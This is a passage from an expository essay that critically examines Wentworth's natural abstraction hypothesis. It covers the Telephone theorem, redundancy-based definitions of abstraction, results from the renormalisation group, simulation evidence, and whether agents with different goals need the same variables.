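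Each round of copying adds an error with variance σ² to a string's length, so after n rounds the difference from the original length has variance nσ². With only one copy per round, there would be a single line of strings and no better way to estimate the original length.

The average length of all the strings in a round behaves differently, because independent errors partly cancel. The first round makes two errors, and their average has a variance of σ²/2. The second round makes four and adds σ²/4. After n rounds the error of the average has a variance of

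σ² (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ² (1 − 2⁻ⁿ).

This is always less than σ², the variance of a single copy. The table gives the typical errors for σ = 1 millimetre.

| Rounds | Error in a single line of copies | Error in the average, two copies of each string | Strings in the branching version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 mm | 0.71 mm | 2 |
| 5 | 2.24 mm | 0.98 mm | 32 |
| 10 | 3.16 mm | 1.00 mm | 1,024 |
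| 20 | 4.47 mm | 1.00 mm | 1,048,576 |

Suppose she knew the original length only to within about 10 millimetres before measuring anything. On a bell-curve model, she would still get about 3.3 bits of information about that length from the average after a hundred rounds, or a million. She would get 0.5 bits from a single line of copies after a hundred rounds and 0.07 after a thousand.

The average carries the information here, but it changes every round, typically by 0.5 millimetres between the first round and the second and by 0.02 millimetres between the tenth and the eleventh. Most of the information that is lost is lost in the early rounds, when there are few strings to average over, and later rounds can't recover it. This is why Wentworth says that partial uncertainty can enter early in a chain even though the later steps have to be almost perfect.

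This requires the number of strings to double every round, which no physical process can sustain for long. A fixed number of copies delays the loss without preventing it. Suppose that each player in the telephone game sends the fragile bit three times, that each copy flips independently with probability 0.05, and that the next player goes by the majority. The error rate per step then falls from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. After 50 steps the bit still provides about 0.17 bits of information, thousands of times as much as with a single copy, but this amount also approaches zero as the line gets longer.

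Information can survive an endless chain of imperfect copies without any averaging of errors. Suppose players in a line copy one bit from each other, and the chance of a flip is 5 per cent at the first step and halves at each step after that. Every step can introduce an error, yet about 0.55 bits survive indefinitely. This is a counterexample to Wentworth's suspicion, which he did not claim to know was true, that an average of independent errors is responsible whenever a constraint becomes exact only in the limit. He may still be right about physical systems, where copying rarely improves with distance unless more copies are involved.

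### Whether the theorem is a tautology

In a comment on *The Telephone Theorem*, Lang gave what he called an uncharitable summary. To predict the source from a distant layer, he wrote, you by definition need to keep only the posterior that layer gives you. He added that the posterior eventually stops changing much, because you can't keep losing information you no longer have. But he also said that tautologies can have interesting structure and that he hadn't found the proof trivial.

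Lang thought that Wentworth wanted to make a stronger claim, with familiar quantities such as the pressure of a gas or the length of a message in place of the posterior. The theorem does not show how to find such quantities in an unfamiliar system. For the gas, physicists find them using their knowledge of conservation laws.

Wentworth argues that the theorem is useful because it makes abstractions easier to find. He wanted a program that could find them in a simulated system, but the direct method would take far too much computation. For a wooden chair divided into small patches, describing how the patches at one end depend on those at the other would require a probability for every combination of states. A hundred patches with ten possible states each have 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. According to the theorem, the program only needs to look for quantities that neighbouring layers share, which means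 solving equations instead of summing over all those combinations. *Natural Abstractions* argues, however, that the theorem is much narrower than Wentworth's descriptions suggest.

The advantage is clearest when a quantity stays exactly the same, because a programmer who has checked one typical step has checked them all. It shrinks when the constraints are only approximate. Neighbouring players agree on the fragile bit 95 per cent of the time, and whether that is good enough depends on how many players there are. The programmer would also have to notice that the average of many strings is reliable even when individual strings are not.

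### Which end of the chain the summary describes

In his comment, Lang also tentatively questioned whether the theorem runs in the right direction. An abstraction, as defined earlier, summarises a nearby system to predict distant things, whereas the posterior in the theorem summarises a distant layer to predict the nearby source. As the chain gets longer, the summarised layer moves further away, but the source stays where it was. Lang therefore didn't see how the theorem could justify discarding information about nearby objects when predicting distant ones.

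In a single chain, statistical dependence runs both ways, so the same information about the source matters for predicting a distant layer and for inferring the source from that layer. Once you know the posterior over the source given the distant layer, the rest of the layer is independent of the source. A person who sees the source and wants to predict the layer therefore only needs to predict which posterior will arise. In the two-part message, she can forget the fragile bit with almost no loss of accuracy if her target is 50 steps away, and she needs the same bit as an observer inferring the source from that distance.

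The reply doesn't cover an agent with many distant targets. Suppose a control room has a thousand switches, each wired to a different town. An engineer needs the position of only one switch to predict the lights in one town, but she needs all thousand positions to predict the lights in every town. Every wire would pass through blankets drawn around the control room, so the theorem applies, and it correctly implies that all thousand bits survive. But it gives no reason to expect the surviving information to be small, so it doesn't resolve Lang's doubt.

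### Finite distances

The theorem describes what happens as the chain becomes infinitely long, but an agent's targets are always a finite distance away. Jenner, Lang and Chan give the example of a rotating gear. Its speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but is irrelevant to an observer in another galaxy because noise has wiped out the information. The same happens over time, and by the heat death of the universe nothing will depend on how fast the gear once turned. Taken literally, the infinite limit would discard the gear's rotation along with the motion of its atoms, and would also discard the cat's position, which the mouse needs.

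Suppose the telephone message also contains a *durable bit*, which flips once in a million steps. In the infinite limit, the original values of both the durable bit and the fragile bit are lost. But over any distance a player might care about, the durable bit is much more likely to keep its original value.

| Steps | Information from the fragile bit | Information from the durable bit |
|---|---|---|
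| 1 | 0.71 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 100 | less than a billionth of a bit | 1.00 bits |
| 10,000 | practically none | 0.92 bits |
| 1,000,000 | practically none | 0.01 bits |

Between about fifty steps and a few thousand, the total hardly changes, so players at any distance in that range should keep the durable bit and forget the fragile one. The useful abstractions may lie on plateaus like this, where one group of fragile details has disappeared and the next has not yet faded. A reader of Wentworth's post similarly suggested recording how far each piece of information travels, to the nearest power of ten, rather than whether it lasts forever.

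Whether real systems have such plateaus is an empirical question. The example has one because its two error rates are so far apart. If a message contained many bits, with error rates spread evenly across the range, the total would decline smoothly, and players at different distances would each place the boundary between surviving and lost information differently. *Natural Abstractions* leaves open whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or blend gradually into one another.

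Wentworth accepted the criticism in 2023, saying that finite distances had been a major focus of his work for the past couple of months. He later admitted that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to them. The reviewer who used the example of molecule 57 was harsher. He thought that the theorem applies only to the infinite case, and that its result there isn't the limit of any sensible result about finite cases.

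The proof contains a modest result for finite chains. A chain can't lose more information in total than it had at the start. If the source holds 2 bits, at most 200 steps can lose a hundredth of a bit or more, however long the chain is. At each remaining step, the probability of any fact about the source given one layer differs from its probability given the next by less than six percentage points on average.

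The same bound is useless for fine detail. A full description of the molecules in half a litre of water would take roughly 2 × 10²⁶ bits, and a source that large could lose a hundredth of a bit at each of 2 × 10²⁸ steps. The bound is useful only when an observer wants to know a few bits about the source, such as which side of the cupboard the cat is on.

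## Whether what survives is coarse and small

Premise 3 requires the variables that survive over a distance to be few and high-level, but the Telephone theorem guarantees neither. The theorem holds even when everything survives, as with the control room's thousand switches, so the surviving variables need not be few. They also need not be high-level. Suppose the players in a line garble all of a message except the last letter of the third word, which they always copy correctly. The theorem still holds, but what survives is a fine detail that would be useless as a summary of the message.

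Wentworth had sometimes made a stronger claim. Jenner, Lang and Chan quote him as saying that, by the theorem, distant parts of a large system interact "only via some relatively low-dimensional summary". They objected that the theorem doesn't show this, and Wentworth conceded the point in his reply. Intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as low-dimensional in practice, but he now thought this was "arguably not true in general at all".

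Counting a summary's dimensions, meaning the numbers it contains, is a meaningful measure of its size only if something limits how precisely an observer can read them. Otherwise, a single number with unlimited digits could encode a million others, for example by taking one digit from each in turn. Noise usually limits this precision, and one can then measure the summary's size in bits.

### Redundancy as the mark of a high-level variable

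In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth proposes that a variable counts as high-level if it can be worked out from each of many separate parts of the system. His main example is a gear spinning in a gearbox. An observer can calculate the gear's rotation speed from any small patch of the metal, by averaging the velocities of the atoms there and allowing for the patch's distance from the axle, and can then use that speed to predict the average motion of every other patch.

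The patches of about a hundred atoms that Wentworth imagines would be too small to show the gear's rotation. At room temperature, heat gives an iron atom a random velocity of about 200 metres per second along any given direction. If the rim of the gear moves at 3 metres per second, the average over a hundred atoms is off by about 20 metres per second, which is too much to detect the rotation. Estimating the speed to within 1 per cent takes about 50 million atoms. A patch of that many atoms is still less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. A cubic centimetre of steel contains more than a million billion such patches, and the speed can be estimated from any one of them.

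The velocity of one atom fails the test because an observer who lost her record of it could not reconstruct it from the rest of the gear. In the standard classical model of a warm solid, the velocities of the other atoms at that moment provide no information about it beyond the gear's overall motion.

### Redrawing one part at a time

To turn this idea into a definition, Wentworth imagines repeatedly throwing away part of a system and filling it in again from what remains.

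1. Start with the actual values of all the variables, and with a probability distribution that describes how they depend on each other.
2. Pick one variable at random and discard its value.
3. Draw a new value for it at random, using its probabilities given the current values of all the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

The *redundant information* in the system is the information about the starting values that remains in the final ones. It is the mutual information I(X⁰; X^∞), where X⁰ is all the starting values and X^∞ is the values after an unlimited number of redraws. Statisticians use almost the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the influence of the starting values to disappear quickly, whereas Wentworth is interested in the information that remains.

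His simplest case has two variables, a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, redrawing either one from the other restores the original result, so the one bit of information lasts forever. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each redraw may introduce an error, and after ten redraws only about 0.01 bits remain.

Information can also last a long time without an exact copy. Suppose a system consists of a stick's length and many independent measurements of it, each with a typical error of 1 millimetre. Each round redraws the length from the measurements, then redraws all the measurements from the new length. With 100 measurements, the length drifts by about 1.4 millimetres over 100 rounds, which loses most of the information a single measurement could have given. With a million measurements, it drifts by only about 0.014 millimetres over the same number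 of rounds.

The stick example also raises a difficulty, because with any finite number of measurements the drift never stops and the original length is eventually lost. The same happens in any finite system where every combination of values has some chance of occurring, so by the strict definition such a system contains no redundant information. Wentworth avoids this by considering infinitely large systems, but then the answer depends on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds goes to infinity first. He left that problem for a mathematician to resolve.

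The definition also includes too much information. If a list contains a million unrelated values and each appears twice, redrawing one entry at a time preserves all of them. Jenner, Lang and Chan suggest counting only information that survives when several variables are redrawn together. This would exclude a value with just one spare copy, but nobody has a principled way to choose how many variables to redraw.

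### From distance to redundancy

Wentworth wanted the redundant information to be the same as the information that survives over distance. He argued that a fact can pass through many layers only if it can be computed from each layer alone. If part of one layer is discarded, the other layers still contain the fact, so the redraw restores it. Everything that survives over a long distance should therefore be a function of the redundant information.

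If this is right, it removes an awkward feature of the Telephone theorem, which gives a different summary for each way of drawing the layers. The same redundant information would work for every choice of layers. For example, once an observer knew how fast the gear was turning, she could learn nothing more about the rattling of one piece of metal from the rattling of a distant piece in any direction.

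The argument is still a sketch. Wentworth said he was aiming for the rigour of physics rather than mathematics, and he expected the proofs to contain subtle errors. Jenner, Lang and Chan had formally proved the Telephone theorem, but they did not prove this result and were not sure that a proof exists. They noted that it is unclear in what sense, if any, the repeated redrawing converges. If the redrawing continues forever, it eventually reaches every layer, so a proof would have to show that the small losses do not add up to a large one.

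Wentworth was more confident. He wrote that the abstractability part of his hypothesis was now "basically proven", though he acknowledged in the same passage that he hadn't yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. Jenner, Lang and Chan replied that abstractability is exactly the claim that the summary has low dimension.

A complete proof would still not settle how much information survives, because it would show only that the surviving information is part of the redundant information. A cat's genome has about 2.5 billion letters, or roughly 5 billion bits uncompressed, and almost every cell in the cat contains a copy. So a lot of information about the cat is highly redundant. It is tiny compared with a description of all the cat's atoms, and that is enough for abstractability as Wentworth worded it. But it is far more than a mouse could use, and two agents with limited memories could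 each keep a different part of it.

### A protein that frightens mice

Mice react defensively to the smell of a cat, apparently in response to a particular kind of molecule. Papes, Logan and Stowers (2010) studied mice with a genetic defect that disables the vomeronasal organ, a sensory organ in the nose, and found that they did not detect the scents that normally trigger this behaviour. The researchers purified the active substances from cats and rats and found that both belonged to the major urinary protein family. *The smell of fear* names the cat protein as Feld4, isolated from cat fur.

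The cat protein is consistent with premise 3, even though a single molecule of it is many thousands of times smaller than a hair. A nanogram of a protein this size contains about 30 billion copies, so if a mouse misses any one of them, it can still tell from the rest that a cat has been there. The kind of protein and the approximate amount would therefore pass the redundancy test, unlike the exact position and vibration of a single molecule.

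The mouse may also learn how recently the cat was there. *Hypothalamic representation of the imminence of predator threat* compared fresh cat saliva with old. The fresher the saliva, the more neurons it activated in the vomeronasal organ and the more strongly the mice froze. Fresh and old saliva activated largely different sets of neurons in a part of the brain that controls defensive behaviour.

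The scent is therefore consistent with premise 3 if "coarse" means "present in many copies", but not if it means "large". The argument needs the first meaning, because copying lets the information survive the loss of any particular molecule. That meaning makes the premise less intuitive, however, because we can't tell from a variable's size whether it is high-level.

### No single atom of a dog

A reader objected to Wentworth that "this is a dog" seems as natural an abstraction as any, but fails the redundancy test at the level of atoms. Any single atom, in any state, could just as well belong to a cat or an elephant. Whether the animal is a dog depends on how its atoms are arranged, much as whether two coins match depends on both coins and can't be determined from either alone.

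Whether "dog" is redundant depends on the size and choice of the parts. Suppose each small piece of an animal lets an observer tell a dog from a cat with only 51 per cent accuracy, and the errors are independent. One piece then provides about 0.0003 bits, but a majority vote among 10,000 pieces is right nearly 98 per cent of the time. If the animal has millions of pieces, many separate groups of 10,000 can each identify it with that accuracy. A single piece is enough if it contains a cell nucleus, because the DNA identifies the species.

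Wentworth agreed that his condition was too strict for everyday concepts. Requiring the information to survive only the loss of one atom would be too weak, since a person can recognise a dog with many more atoms missing. He suggested requiring that most random samples of, say, 2 per cent of the atoms be enough to recognise the dog.

But this can admit information that no individual part contains. Suppose a secret number is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. The line's slope is random, and each part of the system stores a different point on the line. A single point gives no information about the secret, because lines of every crossing height pass through it, but any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. Similar schemes can require any number of parts. Wentworth noted that a scheme that defeats his condition needs each part to hold an enormous amount of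 information, so the condition might still work if the parts' capacity is limited. He described the problem as an active topic of research.

Even a well-chosen set of parts may not stay the right one. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* (2025) points out that the number of cells in a dog varies and that their positions change. This makes it hard to say which fixed list of variables "this dog" summarises. A person can easily follow the dog across a room, but the definition starts from a list of parts and has no rule for changing it.

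### Two particles, described in two ways

Redundancy also depends on how one describes the system. Jenner, Lang and Chan give the example of two particles that tend to be on the same side of a line. Suppose their positions each follow a bell curve with the same spread, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. Each position then provides about 0.74 bits of information about the other.

One can also describe the same pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. If the particles have equal mass, these two quantities are uncorrelated, and for bell curves that makes them independent. The redundancy disappears even though the particles are unchanged and each description can be calculated exactly from the other.

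Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred description. Because interactions are local, it makes sense to use one variable for each small region. A variable that mixes several widely separated regions would be artificial, and an animal's senses wouldn't normally present the world that way. One of his critics objected that physicists often describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it. If that counts as a reasonable description, locality doesn't determine which description to prefer.

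Defining abstraction by distance avoids part of this difficulty. Suppose many particles form a lump one metre across, and the target is its gravitational pull 100 metres away. The total mass and the three coordinates of the centre of mass give the pull to within roughly one part in ten thousand. Five more numbers, which describe how the lump departs from a sphere, reduce the error to about one part in a million. Distance alone makes this summary small, without any noise. The summary needs the same few numbers whether the lump contains a thousand particles or 10³⁰, and whichever variables are used to describe the particles.

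The best high-level description still depends on what is being predicted. In *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014) use the example of a flock of birds, where a scientist often wants to predict the flock's centre of mass and not the position of each bird. They define the best description as the one that best balances accurate predictions against the measurement and computation needed, so it also depends on how much each of these matters.

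### Rooms and offices

Older research gives a reason to expect coarse variables in systems built from loosely connected parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. Using mathematics he had developed with Albert Ando in 1961, he argued that these subsystems behave almost independently in the short run and affect each other only in an aggregate way in the long run.

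Simon's example is a building with well-insulated outer walls. Fairly good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into offices. If the temperatures start out uneven, they soon even out within each room, while the differences between rooms last for days.

A small model shows why. Take two rooms with two offices each. Heat passes between offices in the same room at a rate a, and between any two offices in different rooms at a much lower rate b. The temperature differences then shrink as follows:

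difference between offices in a room ∝ exp(−2(a + b)t)

difference between the rooms' averages ∝ exp(−4bt)

Let a be 1 per hour and b be 0.01 per hour. After three hours, 0.2 per cent of the difference within a room remains, compared with 89 per cent of the difference between the rooms. After two days, about 15 per cent of the difference between the rooms remains. Throughout, each room's average temperature depends on the other room only through that room's average. This is exact here because every office exchanges heat equally with the offices in the other room. In a real building, an office next to the dividing wall would matter more at first, and the average would become sufficient only after a few hours.

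Given the walls, this explains why what survives is both coarse and small. Describing a building with 1,000 offices in 100 rooms takes 1,000 numbers at first, about 100 after a few hours and eventually just one. But the saving depends on how the building is divided. If each room held only one office, there would be no intermediate stage at which an average was useful.

Simon thought that such systems should be common because they are easier to build. He imagined two watchmakers who make watches of 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by phone calls. One first puts together stable units of ten parts, so he loses little work when he is interrupted. The other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred each time a part is added, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon argued that evolution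 would similarly favour organisms made of stable subunits. He also admitted that people might fail to notice or understand complex systems without this structure, so the examples that come to mind may be a biased sample.

Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges* describes a related theory that Fernando Rosas, Anil Seth and five co-authors developed in 2024. They look for ways to group a system's detailed states so that the chance of moving from one group to another is the same for every state in the first group. Once the group is known, knowing the exact state doesn't improve predictions about which group comes next. They tested the theory on a simulated walker moving at random through a city with many streets within each neighbourhood and few between neighbourhoods. The chance of getting from one neighbourhood to another hardly depended on which streets the walker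 took within them.

In an ordinary city this can't hold exactly at every step, because a walker at a bridge is more likely to cross it next than a walker in the middle of a neighbourhood. It becomes a good approximation once the walker has wandered long enough that the starting corner no longer matters. This is Simon's distinction between the short run and the long run.

Rosas thinks living things may only partly fit the theory, since changing one letter of DNA can be catastrophic for the whole organism. But an inherited mutation is a high-level variable by Wentworth's test, because nearly every cell contains it.

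### Finding the best block variable

Physicists have studied coarse variables for decades using the renormalisation group, a method for working out how a system behaves at larger and larger scales. They divide the system into blocks, replace each block with one or a few new variables, calculate how these interact, and repeat. The hard part is choosing the new variables, which used to require insight into the particular system.

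Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2018), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, automated this choice with a rule very close to Wentworth's definition of abstraction. For each block, their algorithm searches for the variable with the most mutual information with the surroundings. It ignores a buffer zone around the block, because otherwise a variable could score well by recording edge details that affect only the immediate neighbours. Calculating the mutual information directly would take far too long, so they estimated it with neural networks.

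The researchers first tried the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets called spins, which point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. For two-by-two blocks, the algorithm learned to weight the four spins about equally. In effect it took a majority vote, the rule physicists had long used. By applying it repeatedly, the researchers also got a good estimate of a known constant that describes how quickly correlations spread as the grid approaches its critical temperature, where it becomes magnetised.

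The dimer model was a harder test. In this model, every site on a grid pairs with exactly one neighbour, like dominoes covering a chessboard. Over long distances the arrangement of pairs behaves like an electric field, which isn't obvious from any one pair. The researchers also added spins that were strongly correlated with a nearby partner but with nothing further away. The algorithm ignored these spins and found the components of the field. A conventional neural network, trained to reproduce the statistics of the block itself, picked up the added spins instead.

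That contrast is good evidence that choosing variables by how well they predict distant parts finds ones that other kinds of compression miss. It doesn't show that a few variables are enough, because the researchers fixed in advance how many the algorithm could use for each block. An algorithm allowed only one variable will always return a small summary, even if it loses a lot of information.

Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018) proved in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* that if the block variables keep all the information a block has about its surroundings, interactions in the simplified system reach no further than those in the original. When they coarse-grained a one-dimensional chain of spins, the description became more complicated as the variables kept less of this information. A bad summary therefore loses accuracy, and the variables it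 leaves out also create complicated interactions among the ones it keeps.

Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* that, for systems that a field theory describes, the variables that best preserve information about distant surroundings are the ones whose correlations fall off most slowly. Physicists already called these the most *relevant* variables and knew how to rank them.

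In the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical temperature, the correlation between spins falls much more slowly with distance than the correlation between local energies. At a distance r, the spin correlation falls as r^(−1/4) and the energy correlation as r^(−2). The table sets both to 1 at a distance of one site.

| Distance in sites | Correlation of spins | Correlation of energies |
|---|---|---|
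| 10 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.000001 |

For weak correlations, mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation. At a distance of 100 sites, the energy at one place therefore provides about one ten-millionth as much information about the energy at another as the spins provide about each other. Someone predicting that far away can keep the direction of the spins and ignore the energy, along with everything whose correlations fall off faster.

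Away from the critical temperature, even less survives. In a hot grid, correlations disappear within a short distance. In a cold grid, nearly all the information a block provides about distant spins is whether most spins point up or down. This is one bit, regardless of how many spins the grid contains.

These results are among the strongest in favour of premise 3, because the smallness follows from the physics and not from the definition, but they concern very regular systems made of many identical parts. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021) presents a faster method for finding the variables and uses it to map the phases of a system from samples alone. *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems* (Gökmen and colleagues, 2024) studies less regular systems, including random networks and a quasicrystal, whose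 pattern never repeats. None of these systems is as irregular as an everyday environment such as a room.

### A simulated network of 50,000 variables

In *Background: Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth directly tested whether what survives is small. He simulated a network of 50,000 variables on a flat surface, with arrows only between near neighbours. Each variable was a weighted sum of those with arrows pointing to it, plus random noise. He thought of this as a rough model of a solid object whose molecules pull on each other and jostle with heat.

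He then picked three neighbourhoods of about 110 variables each, far apart in the network, and calculated how every variable in one covaried with every variable in another. Singular value decomposition splits the resulting table of covariances into patterns. Each pattern pairs a weighted combination of variables in one neighbourhood with a weighted combination in the other, and its *singular value* measures how strongly the two combinations covary. In a linear system like this one, the number of singular values above zero is the number of variables that a complete summary needs.

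| Pattern | Singular value, neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Singular value, neighbourhoods 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 599,000 | 750 billion |
| Second | 122 | 59 billion |
| Third | 0.19 | 251 million |
| Fourth | 0.001 | 2,239 |
| Fifth | 0.0002 | 15 |

Wentworth concluded that the first pair of neighbourhoods needed at most seven summary variables and the second pair at most eight, though the true number was probably about three for each. He also compared the summaries of the first neighbourhood needed to predict each of the other two. The two strongest patterns were nearly identical in both summaries, with correlations of about 0.996, so observers in different places would have needed much the same information. Slides from his talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* list the same singular values for the first pair. The slides also cover billiards and electronics, but these values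 come from the simulated network.

A neighbourhood can affect the rest of the network only through its boundary, so Wentworth checked whether the summary was just a list of the boundary variables. When Wentworth expanded a neighbourhood around a fixed centre, the boundary grew but the number of summary variables stayed about the same.

The count of three is uncertain because Wentworth treated singular values below about a hundred-millionth of the largest one as rounding error. For the second pair, that rule discards a value of 2,239, which is larger than all but one of the values for the first pair. The discarded pattern may have been real, even though the computer couldn't distinguish it from rounding error. Covariance also depends on how widely the variables range, so a strong correlation between two variables that hardly vary can produce a small singular value. Correlations would have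 been a better guide to how much information each pattern provided.

The result also depends on the network's geometry. When Wentworth connected the variables at random, so that any two were only a few steps apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables, and different neighbourhoods no longer reliably needed the same ones. He considered such networks unrealistic, because physical things mostly interact with their neighbours. He also deliberately set the strength of the connections at the boundary between two extremes that give small summaries for uninteresting reasons. With weaker connections, noise destroyed all information over a distance, and with stronger ones, a single pattern dominated the whole network.

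Since every interaction was linear, the simulation had no chaos or triggers. Wentworth expected the model to suit systems in which friction keeps small disturbances small. The simulation therefore supports premise 3 for something like a block of metal, but provides little evidence about a gas or an animal.

In systems with bell-curve noise like this one, a summary might shrink in distinct steps as the distance grows. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* previews, without proof, a result in which a concept shared by two separated observers loses its components one at a time rather than gradually blurring. That would produce the plateaus that a finite version of the Telephone theorem needs.

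### An image generator and the Game of Life

By 2022, Wentworth had mentioned two further experiments that he had tried but not written up. One used neural networks that turn a short list of numbers into a picture. He measured how each part of the picture changed when he slightly altered the inputs. Parts that weren't next to each other depended strongly on the same few combinations of inputs and were otherwise roughly independent. He also took two separately trained networks and found inputs that made them produce nearly the same picture. The networks largely agreed on which small changes to that picture were possible.

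Wentworth said that this worked quite well, but he described the testing as rough and gave no figures. The design also favours this result. Such a network builds the entire picture from one short list, so distant parts must have something small in common. The agreement between two networks is more informative because neither network's design refers to the other, although Wentworth trained both on the same data.

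The other experiment failed. Wentworth and a colleague tried to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead and all change together by a fixed rule. People who watch it quickly learn to see objects, such as the *glider*, a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. A glider's position and direction are a small summary, but someone who knows them can predict where it will be hundreds of steps later, if nothing gets in its way.

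Wentworth reported only that the attempt "basically did not work", but the definitions suggest two reasons. The first is that the glider moves. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* points out that it therefore isn't a summary of any fixed set of cells. The cells that form it now will be empty a few steps later. The second is that the Game of Life has no noise. If someone erases one cell from a complete record of a game, the rule and the previous step determine what the cell was, so the redraw almost always restores it. Nearly every detail of the game is therefore redundant by the resampling definition, so the glider doesn't stand out.

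## Whether agents with different goals need to predict the same things

A mouse, a pet owner, a vet and a flea may all deal with the same cat, but with different goals. According to premise 4, such agents mostly need to use the same variables to make their predictions. Premise 4 is meant to follow from premise 3, so let us suppose that premise 3 is true and only a small summary of the cat has predictable effects far away.

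### What a common pool guarantees

As before, let f(X) be a small summary that predicts everything far from the cat as well as the full detail X does. If an agent cares about a target T that depends only on distant things, then

P(T | X) = P(T | f(X)).

Once the agent knows f(X), nothing more about the cat would improve its predictions of any distant target, whatever the agent wants. The smallest summary that serves a given agent can therefore always be calculated from f(X).

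So these agents all draw on a common pool of information and can ignore what lies outside it. But two agents may need different parts of that pool. For example, one may need the cat's position and another its scent.

Jenner, Lang and Chan attribute to Wentworth the claim that most minds learn subsets of one fairly small set of abstractions. On this view, some minds might track a gear's speed and others its mass or temperature, but none would track the thermal motion of a particular atom. Jenner, Lang and Chan point out that the subsets might hardly overlap.

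The amount of overlap a pool guarantees depends on the pool's size. Suppose two agents each need five variables, drawn at random from the pool.

| Variables in the pool | Average number shared | Chance that they share none |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 97.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000025 | 99.998% |

The two agents must share at least four variables if the pool has only six, but they would probably share none if it had 1,000, even though 1,000 is tiny compared with the number of atoms in the cat. Premise 4 therefore needs the further assumption that the targets different agents care about depend mostly on the same variables in the pool.

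### Five agents around one cat

The table gives some invented but ordinary needs.

| Agent | What it needs to predict | What it needs to know about the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Whether the cat will reach it in the next few seconds | Position, direction, speed, whether it is about to pounce |
| Bird on a low branch | Whether the cat will climb or leap within reach | Position, direction, speed, whether it is about to pounce |
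| Owner | Whether the cat will come home to eat tonight | Rough position, hunger, habits, health |
| Vet | How the cat will respond to a drug | Weight, age, health of the kidneys |
| Flea in the coat | Where it can feed, and whether the cat will dislodge it | Warmth of the skin, thickness of the nearby hair, movement of the hairs around it |

The mouse and the bird need almost the same summary, although one is watching from the floor and the other from a tree. The owner's summary overlaps with theirs but is coarser. Identifying which of 16 gardens the cat is in takes 4 bits. Locating it to the nearest ten centimetres within a garden ten metres square takes about 13 more. Anyone with the full 17 bits could work out the owner's 4, so the owner and the mouse are tracking the same thing at different levels of precision.

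The mouse and the vet share no entries in this table, although both use coarse facts about the same animal. Both also have distant targets in the relevant sense, since hours of chemistry separate the vet's dose from its result. The inference therefore has a gap, because two agents can both obey premise 3 and still need different things.

The flea needs detail that the others can ignore, because its targets lie among the hairs. The argument itself implies this, since the definition of an abstraction covers only variables that are not near the system. But a flea waiting on the carpet for a host needs to know whether a large, warm animal is coming, and so does the mouse. Which summary an agent needs depends on how far its target is from the system, and that distance can change from one moment to the next.

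Agents with different goals may need to predict some of the same things, partly because some variables have many more distant effects than others. The cat's position affects which mouse is in danger, which birds take off, which door someone has to open and which chair gets covered in fur. The health of its kidneys affects fewer things outside the cat. An agent predicting an arbitrary distant target is therefore more likely to need the cat's position than its kidney health. How much more likely depends on which goals agents actually have, which these invented examples don't show.

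The mouse and the bird may each need only some combination of the cat's position and speed, rather than the two separate values. If the mouse cares only about how long it has before the cat arrives, the minimal summary is the cat's distance divided by its speed. A cat 4 metres away running at 8 metres per second is then equivalent to one 2 metres away running at 4 metres per second, because either will arrive in half a second. The bird might need a different combination.

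Jenner, Lang and Chan use the gear to illustrate the same problem. One mind could track its speed and its temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. Varying the weights would produce endless slightly different abstractions from the same information. Wentworth's hypothesis therefore also claims that the abstractions minds use form a roughly discrete set, which includes speed and temperature but not arbitrary mixtures of them. No one has proved this yet, because the existing mathematics defines all the redundant information at once and doesn't divide it into separate concepts.

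An agent with many targets has a reason to keep the variables separate. If it needs ten different combinations of distance and speed, it could store just those two variables and calculate the combinations from them, instead of storing ten numbers. It could then also calculate a combination it hadn't foreseen needing. A simple creature with one fixed target gets no such benefit.

### What agents want to control

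Wentworth draws a parallel conclusion about control. If an agent's goals involve only distant things, it cares about the state of a system only through the summary f(X). Any two detailed states with the same summary are then equally good for the agent, provided that the summary also captures the effects of intervening on the system.

For example, someone who wants a computer to produce a certain result cares whether a transistor is on or off, but not about its exact voltage. A reader objected that low-level details might still matter as a means to an end. Wentworth replied that the end is a particular value of f(X). An engineer may have to adjust a voltage to switch the transistor on, but any voltage that does so works equally well.

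He infers that agents with different goals will compete to control the same high-level variables, especially those with far-reaching effects. To compete this way, agents must care about the same variables, but they needn't want the same outcomes. The mouse wants the cat to be far away and the owner wants it at home, so both care about its location.

The inference has the same gap as before, since two agents may want to control different parts of f(X). Wentworth partly addresses this gap by considering agents that plan far ahead. In a strategy game such as *StarCraft*, a player with enough time can move her units anywhere on the map and replace her buildings, so their current positions make little difference to what she can do much later. Her long-run options depend instead on the amount of resources she has. Wentworth suggests that people call something a resource partly because it determines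 their options in the distant future.

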